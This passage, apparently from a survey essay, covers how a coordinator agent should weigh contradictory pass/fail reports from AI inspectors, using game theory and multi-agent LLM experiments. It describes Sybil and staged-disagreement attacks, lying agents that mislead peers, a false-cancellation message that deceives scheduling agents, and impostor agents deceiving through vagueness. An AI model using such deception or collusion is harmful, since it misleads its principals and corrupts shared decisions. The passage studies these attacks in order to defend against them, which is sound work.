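In the extreme case, A and B are one actor under two names. Computer scientists call this the *Sybil problem*, in which one actor creates many identities so that a single claim appears to come from many independent sources. Li and colleagues point out that an agent system is open to the same attack through extra identities or communication channels. Counting deviators fails here because each additional name makes the false explanation look better and takes the attacker almost no effort to create.

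Suppose C reports "fail" and every other source reports "pass". If the coordinator believes the sources err independently on 1% of builds, each additional pass multiplies its odds that the build is good by 99. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that one actor controls all the passing sources and makes them report "pass" for every build. The chance that the build is broken is then 10% with two passes and about 11% with ten, because a single actor can produce ten passes as easily as two.

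With a hundred passes, it rises to 23%, and the coordinator should hold the build. Perfect agreement among that many inspectors is slight evidence that a single actor controls them, because a hundred honest inspectors that each err once in a hundred builds would all pass a sound build only about 37% of the time, while a single actor's identities would do so every time.

An attacker who knows this can stage some disagreement. Li and colleagues give an example from Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden "wolves" try to survive among villagers who vote to eliminate suspects. One wolf accuses another, the villagers eliminate the accused, and the accuser gains their trust because the accusation was true. In the same way, an attacker who controls both A and B could have B report "fail" on a few broken builds that A passes. The coordinator would then see the lone errors it expects from independent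 inspectors, and would have more reason to trust the pair when both pass the build the attacker cares about.

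## Whether a language model's message can be off the path

When a source is a language model, almost none of its messages is off-path in the strict sense, because almost none has probability zero.

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

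P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability unless the computer rounds it to zero. The probability of a message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. A model that samples from its softmax therefore plays a completely mixed strategy, and a receiver that knows this strategy never has to divide zero by zero.

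Training discourages models from giving any word a probability near zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the training penalty for a word the model gave probability P is −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text, which has a weight close to one, and a nearly uniform distribution over all words. This looks like a strategy with a tremble that never shrinks to zero.

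Such a tremble also need not stay isolated. Hewitt and colleagues took a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, mixed some uniform noise into its word probabilities, and sampled text from it. Once the noise produced a word that did not fit, the model had no data on what should follow, and the rest of the text was nonsense.

### Messages that really are impossible

Developers often use *truncated sampling*, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero and scales up the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, the older model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out every other token.

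Suppose C's report is a single word. On 99% of sound builds, C's model gives "fail" a probability of 4%, and on the other 1% it misreads the build and gives "fail" 96%. Without truncation, C reports "fail" on about 5% of sound builds. With truncation at p = 0.95, C reports "fail" only on the builds it misreads, and always does so on those, so the rate drops to 1%. "Fail" now has probability zero on most sound builds, but the coordinator doesn't know which builds C misreads, so from its standpoint the probability is still positive. Truncation removes the random slips but not the misreadings, which C will repeat if the coordinator asks again.

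*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a condition under which truncation removes every token that has zero probability under the true distribution. If the model never overestimates a token's probability by more than τ, dropping every token it gives a probability of τ or less achieves this. But the true distribution is that of text, which contains many false statements, so a wrong "pass" can be an ordinary word in its context.

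Software can also restrict C's output to "pass" or "fail", so that C cannot send "timeout". On an authenticated channel, where C signs its reports with a secret key, A cannot realistically send a report in C's name. Neither measure excludes the reports pass, pass, fail, since all three can be well formed and authentic but still contradictory. If an excluded message does arrive, the coordinator should suspect a bug in the format check or a stolen key before it considers trembles.

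### Improbable instead of impossible

A message that is very improbable under the receiver's model of its sources is a workable substitute for an off-path message. That model consists of estimates of how often each source sends each kind of report in each situation, and how often particular reports occur together.

The definition has to refer to kinds of reports, because any particular long text is improbable. If a report has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, even if it is the sort of report the receiver expected. The coordinator should therefore first group reports by what they imply for its decision, here "pass" and "fail", and then estimate how probable the combination is.

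If the three inspectors err independently on 1% of builds, they will contradict each other on about 3% of builds. A pipeline with roughly Cloudflare's volume of 131,000 runs a month would produce about 3,900 contradictions a month. Its developers could investigate a sample and count how often each inspector was wrong, and how often two were wrong together. A theorist using vanishing trembles could freely choose the ratio of joint oversights to false alarms, but this pipeline has an actual ratio, which the developers could estimate from their counts, though perhaps only roughly.

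Bayes' rule doesn't specify how improbable a combination of messages must be before the receiver treats it as a special case, but the receiver needs such a threshold to decide when to doubt its own model. Suppose a shared fault makes A and B both pass 1% of broken builds, and all three inspectors also err independently. The table gives the probability that the build is broken after pass, pass, fail, as calculated by a coordinator whose model omits the shared fault and by one whose model includes it.

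| Independent error rate | Shared fault left out | Shared fault included |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.0011% | 92% |

As the inspectors get more reliable, the first coordinator becomes more confident that the build is sound, but the true chance that it is broken rises. The shared fault produces these reports on about one build in a thousand. At an error rate of 1%, independent errors produce them about nine times as often, so leaving the fault out of the model does limited harm. At 0.1%, the two causes are about equally common. A sensible threshold is therefore the probability that something missing from the model would produce the same reports.

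### Cheap talk with noisy observers

Economists have studied the same change from impossible to improbable messages in games of *cheap talk*, where sending a message does not itself affect anyone's payoff and the receiver cannot verify what it says. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999), a draft of the article published in 2002, considers a policy maker who must match a policy to a number that two experts both know. One expert wants a lower outcome than the policy maker does, and the other wants a higher one.

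Suppose the number lies between −10 and 10, and each expert's preferred outcome is 1 away from the policy maker's. In one of Battaglini's equilibria, both experts report the truth. If the first nevertheless reports 4 and the second 3, the policy maker concludes that the number is −10. Both experts hate the resulting policy, so neither wants to cause a mismatch. The belief is absurd, but Bayes' rule permits it because the two reports always match in equilibrium. Battaglini shows that such equilibria exist as long as the two experts' biases total at most half the range of the number.

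Suppose each expert has a small chance of unknowingly observing a random number instead of the true one. Reports of 4 and 3 then become ordinary evidence. Most likely, one expert is right and the other has made a mistake, so the number is either 4 or 3, and the policy maker should choose a policy somewhere between the two. The punishment disappears, and at least one expert can gain by shading its report. Battaglini proves that with any such noise, however small, there is no equilibrium in which both experts report the whole truth.

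The result changes if the policy maker must decide two separate questions. Each expert can then report on the question where its interests agree with the policy maker's. Every pair of answers describes a possible situation, so no pair is off-path and full revelation is still possible despite the noise. Cloudflare's reviewers divide their work in a similar way. The drawback is that a wrong answer contradicts nothing, so the receiver has no warning of it.

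*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) gives a way to do nearly as well with a single question. For example, a hundred small intervals can each be given a two-digit label, with one sender reporting the first digit and the other the second. Intervals that share a digit are placed far apart, so a lie about one digit moves the receiver's decision much further than the liar wants. Every combination of digits occurs in equilibrium, so the receiver never needs an arbitrary belief. But an honest mistake moves the decision just as far, so the scheme suits only sources that are almost always right. It also requires a range that is large compared with the senders' biases.

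It breaks down if the senders' observations are slightly blurred rather than occasionally random, because a sender near the edge of an interval cannot tell which interval the other sender believes the number is in. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires equilibria to survive this kind of noise too. In the equilibria that survive, only one sender changes its message at the boundary between two intervals. The receiver then learns only roughly where the number lies, and unless the senders' biases are close to zero, neither a larger range nor more senders will bring the receiver close to knowing the exact number.

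The inspectors face this boundary problem if soundness is a matter of degree. All three switch from "pass" to "fail" at the same level of quality, so tiny differences in what they see can make their reports contradict each other when a build is near that level. Such a contradiction is weak evidence that any inspector is unreliable and better evidence that the build is borderline.

### Contradictions as part of normal play

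*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) also studies opposed senders who report a score and lose more by telling larger lies, but it puts the noise in the receiver's reading. Some equilibria always lead the receiver to the right action, but none of these is robust to a small chance of misreading.

Vaccari also proves that any equilibrium that survives has unprejudiced beliefs. If the receiver misreads each report independently, the probability of two misreadings becomes negligible compared with that of one as the noise vanishes. This argument supports the rule of preferring a single deviator only when the noise is independent.

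In the equilibria that Vaccari recommends instead, contradictions are routine. Suppose A wants every build merged and C wants every build held. Each gains 1 from getting its way and loses an amount equal to the distance between its report and the true score. The coordinator should merge if the true score is at least zero, and when the reports have opposite signs it follows the one farther from zero. If the true score is 1/4, each inspector tells the truth half the time. When they lie, A reports a number drawn uniformly from between 1/4 and 3/4, and C reports one drawn uniformly from between −3/4 and −1/4. The reports then have opposite signs half the time, and the coordinator wrongly holds the build 3/8 of the time overall. If the true score is above 1/2, C would lose more by fooling the coordinator than it would gain, so both inspectors tell the truth.

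### An impossible combination in the laboratory

Lai and colleagues tested how people respond when a combination of messages cannot be true. Two senders saw which cell in a two-by-two grid was the true one. One reported "left" or "right", the other reported "up" or "down", and a receiver then chose a cell. With four cells, every pair of reports could be true, and receivers found the true cell 84% of the time in the last 30 of 50 rounds.

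The experimenters then removed the bottom-right cell, so that "right" and "down" could no longer both be true. Receivers now found the true cell 67% of the time, although guessing among three cells is easier than among four. Both senders told the truth and the receiver found the cell in only 50% of rounds, compared with 84% before. Truthful reporting was still an equilibrium, but only if receivers who heard "right" and "down" chose the top-left cell at least 80% of the time, which would punish a liar. They chose it only 21% of the time. The top-left cell makes both reports false, and 77% of the time receivers chose a cell that made only one false. When the experimenters asked them at the end which cell was the true one after such a pair, no receiver named the top-left cell.

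These responses made lying profitable. When the true cell was bottom-left, the first sender earned 20 points by truthfully reporting "left", but more than 35 on average by reporting "right" if the other sender told the truth. In this situation, 40% of reports were truthful, compared with 89% in the game with four cells.

Kreps-Wilson consistency allows the punishing belief, because the trembles can make a double error more likely than either single error. Battaglini's noise model rules it out, because each sender has one error probability for all cells, and two errors then become negligible compared with one. The receivers' choices fit Battaglini's model, so in this game people treated the deviation as isolated to one sender.

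The message format also mattered. In another version with four cells, each sender could recommend any cell, so the two senders could contradict each other, and receivers found the true cell only 48% of the time. Lai and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory face unlikely events more often than impossible ones. They suggest an experiment in which the fourth cell is very rare instead of absent.

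### Receivers that learn their responses

The receivers in these models calculate a belief and then act on it, but a neural network trained to coordinate maps messages directly to an action. If its sources never contradicted one another in training, the training did not determine its response to the messages pass, pass, fail. That response depends on how the network generalises from other inputs, and it need not correspond to any sequence of trembles. Two networks that perform equally well in training can respond differently to the same contradictory messages.

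A related problem arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Agents trained by *self-play*, or playing with copies of themselves, develop private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to get a partner to play the leftmost card. A partner from another training run does not know the convention and may make moves that make no sense under it.

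*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes training each agent to act as if all past moves came from a fixed strategy π₀ and all future moves will come from π₁, the strategy it is learning. The simplest π₀ picks moves at random. Every move then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief after any history, as it does with Kreps and Wilson's completely mixed strategies. Unlike Kreps and Wilson, the paper does not take a limit in which the random moves vanish. It proves that π₁ is unique for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in π₁, so in principle independent training runs should agree.

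A player who thinks past moves were random learns only from the facts a partner's move reveals, not from the partner's choice to make it. In a test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free or pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but when the researchers paired agents from different training runs, about half the pairs disagreed about what the light meant and lost 10. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which treats past moves as random, remove the barrier and earn 5 every time.

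A coordinator trained this way would ignore bare reports of "pass" and "fail", since random inspectors would send them regardless of the build. It would keep its initial belief of one in ten and merge, unless C supplied something the coordinator could check, such as a failing test. To recover some of the information in partners' choices, Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure, using the strategy from one level as π₀ for the next. The table gives average Hanabi scores out of 25. The comparison with the self-play agents is rough because they came from earlier work and had a different network design.

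| Agents | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Partner imitating human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) returned to an older method, in which each level learns the best response to the level below. That method had scored about 17 with partners from other runs in the 2021 experiments.

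Off-belief learning does not fully solve the problem of rare inputs. In the pet game, higher-level agents from different runs began to diverge, although in theory they should be identical. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that seldom came up in training. A developer could adapt the method to the coordinator by giving π₀ the inspectors' actual error rates, including the rates of joint errors, but would face the same problem. If the inspectors err independently on 1% of builds, a broken build that receives pass, pass, fail occurs only about once in 100,000 builds. The developer would have to generate extra examples of such cases, then reduce their weight in training so that the coordinator did not learn to expect them too often.

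## What multi-agent AI systems assume, and how agents respond to contradiction

A developer can give a language model the reports and a rule for combining them, instead of calculating a coordinator's beliefs with Bayes' rule or training a network for the task. The rule might be to follow the majority, check each report, or trust the sources with the best records. Each rule depends on an assumption about which deviations occur together.

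### Majority voting

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the same small task to several language models, groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group. If each model independently errs on 5% of tasks, a majority of five models is wrong on about 0.1%. The system adds more models when a vote is close, and with up to 13 it reaches 3.4 errors per million.

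Among 2f + 1 agents, the correct ones outvote up to f wrong ones. Patel and colleagues consider this enough because they treat a model's errors as *crash faults*, meaning answers that are wrong but not adversarial. In distributed computing, the term usually means only that a component stops responding. Unlike a crashed component, a mistaken model can add a vote to a false answer.

The vote's reliability therefore depends on whether the assumptions about those mistakes hold. Patel and colleagues assume that the agents err independently and that each is right more than half the time. They justify independence by the agents' different random seeds and sampling settings, but both Chen and colleagues and Althoubi found that new samples from one model often repeat an earlier mistake. Mixing model families, as the system does, should help more. If a shared fault still causes most of the agents to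 err on one task in a hundred, adding agents cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

Patel and colleagues also assume that when agents err, they rarely give the same wrong answer. The probability that all the erring agents give the same wrong answer is at most 1 / (m − 1), where m is the number of possible answers. With free-form answers, m is large, so wrong votes rarely match. The inspectors have only two possible reports, so the bound is 1, and any two false reports about the same build are identical.

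### Faults of any kind, up to a limit

A *Byzantine fault* is one in which a component may behave in any way, including by coordinating with other faulty components. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some may be traitors. If the messages are unsigned, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

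Three agents cannot cope with even one traitor if their messages are unsigned. Suppose C tells the coordinator "pass", and the release agent tells the coordinator that it heard "fail" from C. Either C told them different things or the release agent is misreporting, and the coordinator cannot tell which. A fourth agent that also heard from C could settle the matter. Signatures could too, because the release agent would then have to produce a "fail" signed by C.

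The larger number is thus needed for several receivers to agree. A single coordinator that hears from every inspector directly needs only 2f + 1 of them, even if the faulty ones lie and conspire, because f + 1 honest inspectors who report the same fact outvote any f others. With three inspectors, the coordinator can tolerate one false report but not two, whether they come from lies or errors.

The Byzantine model is an unusual rule for forming beliefs because it contains no probabilities. The designer chooses f in advance, and the system must cope with any behaviour by up to f agents, including coordinated deception. If f is 1, only a sound build can explain pass, pass, fail. If f is 2, the build could be sound or defective, and a coordinator would need five inspectors to guarantee an answer. The model doesn't specify how to choose f, and a defect in an AI model that several agents share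 can make more than f of them faulty at once.

### Letting the receiver judge

A receiver can also evaluate what each message contains. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a method of this kind, Self-Anchored Consensus, for agents that exchange answers over a network. In each round, an agent:

1. scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer, using the same checking prompt for all of them;
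2. discards the lowest-scoring neighbours, up to a fixed number F, provided they scored below its own answer; and
3. revises its answer in the light of those that remain.

Lee and colleagues count both honest mistakes and deliberate deception as Byzantine because a receiver cannot tell them apart. The filter treats them alike. The only difference is that an agent that made an honest mistake may correct it in a later round, so Lee and colleagues regard it as temporarily Byzantine.

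Lee and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that relies on the senders' confidence. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had each agent adopt the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. An agent that lies about its answer can also lie about its confidence. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on groups of four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. The table gives the agents' average accuracy before and after discussion when every agent could talk to every other.

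| Questions | Senders' stated confidence | Receivers' own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 53% → 42% | 54% → 54% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 69% → 14% | 70% → 70% |

On the commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, a single false claim of certainty led nearly the whole group to answer incorrectly. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented this, but the discussion did not improve the agents' average accuracy.

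Another version of Zheng and colleagues' method uses a small classifier to estimate each agent's confidence from the model's internal activations, instead of asking the agent. In groups of seven where six agents were always wrong, this version led every agent to the seventh's correct answer on ten arithmetic problems and ten safety questions, provided all the agents could communicate directly. The developer needs access to the internals of every agent's model, which rules out agents that run on another company's servers.

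Lee and colleagues prove that if the network has enough connections and an agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee concerns scores, so its usefulness depends on how well the receiver can check the answers. To score the "pass" reports from A and B and the "fail" report from C, the coordinator would have to inspect the build itself. If it runs on the same model as A and B, it may miss the same defect, give C the lowest score and discard the only true report.

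### Keeping a record of each source

A receiver that cannot judge a message may still know something about its sender. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses evidence about both. As a language model reads a message, the system records the model's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each part of its input. Simple classifiers use these weights to estimate whether the message breaks one of six standards, including factual accuracy, logical consistency and clarity. The system blocks suspicious messages and logs violations by sender so that it can isolate repeat offenders. A false report that a build passed would be hard for the system to catch, because the report is clear, relevant and consistent with itself, and the model's input may contain no sign that the build is broken.

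In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) instead rely on the sources' past results. They first tested whether small models use such a record when given one. They showed the models five earlier questions on which one peer had always been right and another always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles on the current question, so that trusting the record would lead to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by at most 11 percentage points and sometimes rose, so the models were mostly ignoring the record.

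When both peers gave wrong answers to mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B dropped from 73% to 5%, although a version trained to work alone got 65% right. The training partly explains the drop, because one of the two peers was always correct and copying a peer was usually rewarded.

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues split the task. The model first sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. It then answers the current question using the profiles but not the history. In one test, a truthful peer competed with three that inserted errors into their answers. On difficult science questions, the profiles raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 90% to 100% and that of GPT-5.2 from 92.5% to 97.5%, compared with versions that received the same answers and no history. The test had only 40 questions, so each one counts for 2.5 points. The profiles also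 make a receiver vulnerable to a trusted source that becomes unreliable. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%.

Trust scores of this kind drop the assumption that errors are isolated over time, since a past error lowers trust in the source's next message. They keep the assumption that errors are isolated across sources, because each source has its own record. The individual records of A and B look the same whether they miss different broken builds or always the same ones. When the reports are pass, pass, fail, that difference can decide whether the coordinator should merge, so the coordinator also needs a record of how often A and B are wrong together.

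Li and colleagues propose a system that would store the evidence for each belief and check whether the sources are independent before passing the belief on. One reason is that an agent's early error can enter a shared memory as an assumption, and agents can later mistake it for corroboration. Li and colleagues have not measured how well such a system would work.

### Agents that only have to agree

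Several experiments show how language models behave when their peers are unreliable. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running on Qwen3-8B or all on Qwen3-14B, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and the group could settle on any of these, so no starting number was more correct than another. A run succeeded if, within 50 rounds, at least two thirds of the group voted to stop when all the honest agents held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. Without any adversary, only 42% of runs succeeded.

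Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement in 59% of runs when their instructions warned that Byzantine agents might be present, and in 75% when the instructions instead said that every agent was honest and cooperative. The warning appears to have made agreement harder, but the reassurance may account for as much of the difference. Separating the two effects would require a test with instructions that include neither.

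Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, and even one made the success rate collapse. The groups failed by running out of time and hardly ever agreed on an invalid result. The Byzantine agents had too few votes to cause this, because the eight honest agents made up at least two thirds of every group. The honest agents either failed to converge or failed to notice that they had. They reacted to disruption by hesitating, which does a coordinator less harm than merging a broken build but can still stop a pipeline.

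### One false witness

When agents are trying to establish a fact, a liar can do more than delay them. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which characters move an object from place to place. No agent had seen every move, but together they had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. Two agents had seen the last move, and in half of the runs one of them lied about it to mislead the group.

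The researchers ran 120 stories in both conditions with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. All five agents in a group used the same model. The table shows how the four agents other than the potential liar voted after three rounds of discussion. A majority means at least three of these four agents.

| Outcome | Everyone honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
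| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates the agents' failure. The agents were told that at most one participant was unreliable, and the researchers had checked that exactly two accounts then fit the testimony, one in which the liar is unreliable and one in which the honest witness is. Each account requires one unreliable participant, as when A reports "pass" and B reports "fail", so counting unreliable participants does not help choose between them. The agents were allowed to answer "unknown", and the evidence supported that answer. The clear failures are the 43% of runs in which most of the honest agents endorsed the false location.

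This also changes how the models compare. The liar raised the share of votes for the false location by 38 to 44 percentage points, with no detectable difference between the models. Grok-4.5 seems the most fragile because it was the best at finding the truth when everyone was honest and the worst with a liar present, but it lost many of its correct majorities because its agents answered "unknown", whereas DeepSeek-v4-pro's errors were concentrated on the liar's location. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 ran with reasoning effort set to low and DeepSeek-v4-pro with none, so stronger settings might give better results.

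The most damaging lies left the true story intact and added one invented move at the end, possibly because agents could believe them without rejecting anything the honest witness had seen.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the agent in the liar's role left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the other agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories. When it made one false statement before leaving, they did so in 37. The honest agents kept repeating the statement to one another, so the liar's deviation spread even though the liar sent nothing more.

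Yan and colleagues also asked three observers, who had seen none of the moves, to read the finished discussion. Their position was much like the coordinator's. The observers reached a true majority in 32 stories and a false one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the agents who had taken part. When observers joined the discussion, there were even fewer false majorities, but also fewer true ones.

### Why agents resist in some tests and yield in others

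Zheng and colleagues were much more optimistic, concluding that language-model agents can exceed the classical limit of fewer than one third faulty members. In their groups of seven, one to six agents were "malicious". Even with six, the agents' final accuracy on arithmetic problems was between 69% and 87%, depending on who could talk to whom.

Their malicious agents, however, were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. In groups of six weaker agents and one strong one, 63% to 71% of answers were already correct before any discussion. The strong agent can account for at most 14 of those percentage points, so the weaker agents must have been right more than half the time. On the safety questions, where only 23% to 34% of initial answers were right, the result depended heavily on the network. The group got nine of ten questions right when the strong agent was at the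 centre of a star network, and one of ten when a weak agent was.

Another difference is that an agent can redo an arithmetic problem but cannot go back and watch who moved the object. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how much this matters. They re-asked questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, after showing it wrong answers from its peers. The table gives the share of correct answers that the model gave up for the peers' answer, averaged over 23 open-weight models.

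| Test | One wrong peer | Wrong majority with one correct dissenter | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge, multiple choice | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| GPQA: difficult science, multiple choice | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| SimpleQA: recalling single facts | 43% | 55% | 71% |

Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no reason to keep. Even among the answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 15% on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

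The models' competence predicted how often they yielded, but their size did not. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and yielding was −0.92. On SimpleQA, the models yielded more often on numbers and dates than on people's names. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model yields most when the answer contains nothing it can check.

Giving up a correct answer can be reasonable. Suppose a receiver and four peers each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent. If the peers unanimously contradict the receiver, their answer is 1,728 times as likely to be right as the receiver's, so the receiver should switch. If the peers are copies that always answer alike, the two answers are equally likely to be right. The experimenters made the peers wrong together every time, but a receiver could not know this from the answers alone. Whether it should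 have switched depends on how independent it had reason to think the peers' errors were.

For that reason Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a correct answer from its peers. Instructions that made models more stubborn made them worse at this. With the strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Only reasoning step by step before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in MMLU subjects where the models could derive the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Unlike an instruction to be sceptical, a derivation gives the receiver evidence that did not come from its peers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise recommends treating peers' answers as claims to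 check rather than as votes, after finding that false agreement misleads models more effectively than true agreement corrects them.

Agents that can examine a system do well even when a report about it is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave agents a computer network to repair and a user's description of the problem. The agents scored 0.96 out of 1 when the description blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause, about the same as with accurate descriptions. These cases are fairly easy because the network had a real fault that even an agent that trusted the description would come across. A report of a fault that does not exist is a better test of whether an agent checks what it is told.

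The opposite happens when agents can't check a claim. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents arrange meetings for professors and students. One agent falsely told another that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled. The deception succeeded every time when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. However, the researchers had developed the false messages on GPT-5.4 and think that further work would have made them more effective. Some agents changed the calendar even after noting that nobody had confirmed the cancellation.

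An agent that receives a contradictory message can leave things as they are and ask for the missing evidence, without deciding whether to believe the message. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) treats this as the correct response when someone falsely accuses an agent of a mistake and the evidence that would clear it is outside its workspace. The paper also describes how agents damage sound work instead.

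Agents may also fail to correct a false belief when they have evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents work on long tasks, the run contained evidence against the false belief, but the agents never used it. The sample includes only failures, so it does not show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

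### Responding to who agrees

The coordinator should give less weight to agreement between A and B if they share a model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that models tend to do the opposite. They showed 12 open-weight models the unanimous wrong answers of seven peers. When the peers were unlabelled, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of cases. The rate was 16.4% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family and 6.9% when they were labelled as GPT models, the peers least likely to share its mistakes. The decrease for GPT is statistically significant, but the increase for the model's own family is significant only if one unusual model is left out.

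Even meaningless labels had this effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" in their instructions yielded to a wrong majority from their own group in 16.4% of cases and to a wrong majority from "Group Green" in 4.2%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate at which they yielded to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups.

In the running example, C is a lone dissenter, and the evidence on how much a lone dissenter helps is mixed. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct dissenter lowered the rate of yielding by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter made no difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the model yielded in 21.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% when there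 was no dissenter.

Conformity can also hide a contradiction from the coordinator. If C reads the passes from A and B before it reports, it may change its own "fail" to a "pass", and the coordinator receives three passes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so C still has the information, but the coordinator never receives it. Hiding the inspectors' reports from one another avoids this.

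### How far beliefs move

A receiver should change its mind more for strong evidence than for weak evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this with two-player poker, where one can calculate what a player should believe about the opponent's hand from the cards and the opponent's bets. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, now an old model, for its beliefs 1,084 times. It gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. After a bet, its beliefs moved three to six times as far as they should have, and the size of the change was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (the correlation was about 0.06).

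A coordinator that updated like this would react about as strongly to a contradiction from a careless inspector as to one from an inspector that is almost never wrong. The poker result concerns one model in one game, and models respond to some features of a message. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, peers that gave wrong answers were less persuasive when they said they were certain than when they simply stated the answer. On MMLU, they were slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line reason. Those reasons supported wrong answers, so their effect doesn't show that the models checked them.

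### Whether the peer erred or lied

The coordinator's trust in C's next report should depend on why the last one was false, but experiments have mostly left that question out. Yan and colleagues wrote an optional question about which source was unreliable but did not use it in the main experiment. In *POIROT* (2026), agents vote on which of their peers caused a failure, but the vote doesn't establish whether that peer made a mistake or meant to deceive. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tests whether language models can infer the intentions behind another agent's behaviour. None of these experiments tests whether a receiver can tell a mistaken source from a lying one when both send the same false message.

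Chugh and colleagues argue that deception can be impossible to distinguish from honest communication, for instance when the truth comes out only later or when each agent sees only part of a plot. A person may also give an agent false information to pass on. In the scheduling experiment, the models refused direct requests to lie but relayed falsehoods that their users had presented as facts, so honest agents sent messages that were part of a deception.

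A careful liar may not produce a contradiction. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. All the players used Llama 3.2. The impostors seldom told outright lies and mostly deceived by being vague, though this rarely improved their chances of winning. If A answered "no serious problems that I can see" on a broken build, its report would not clearly conflict with C's "fail", and the coordinator might not notice a discrepancy. Requiring every inspector to report "pass" or "fail" at least forces a dishonest one to make a claim that can turn out to be false.

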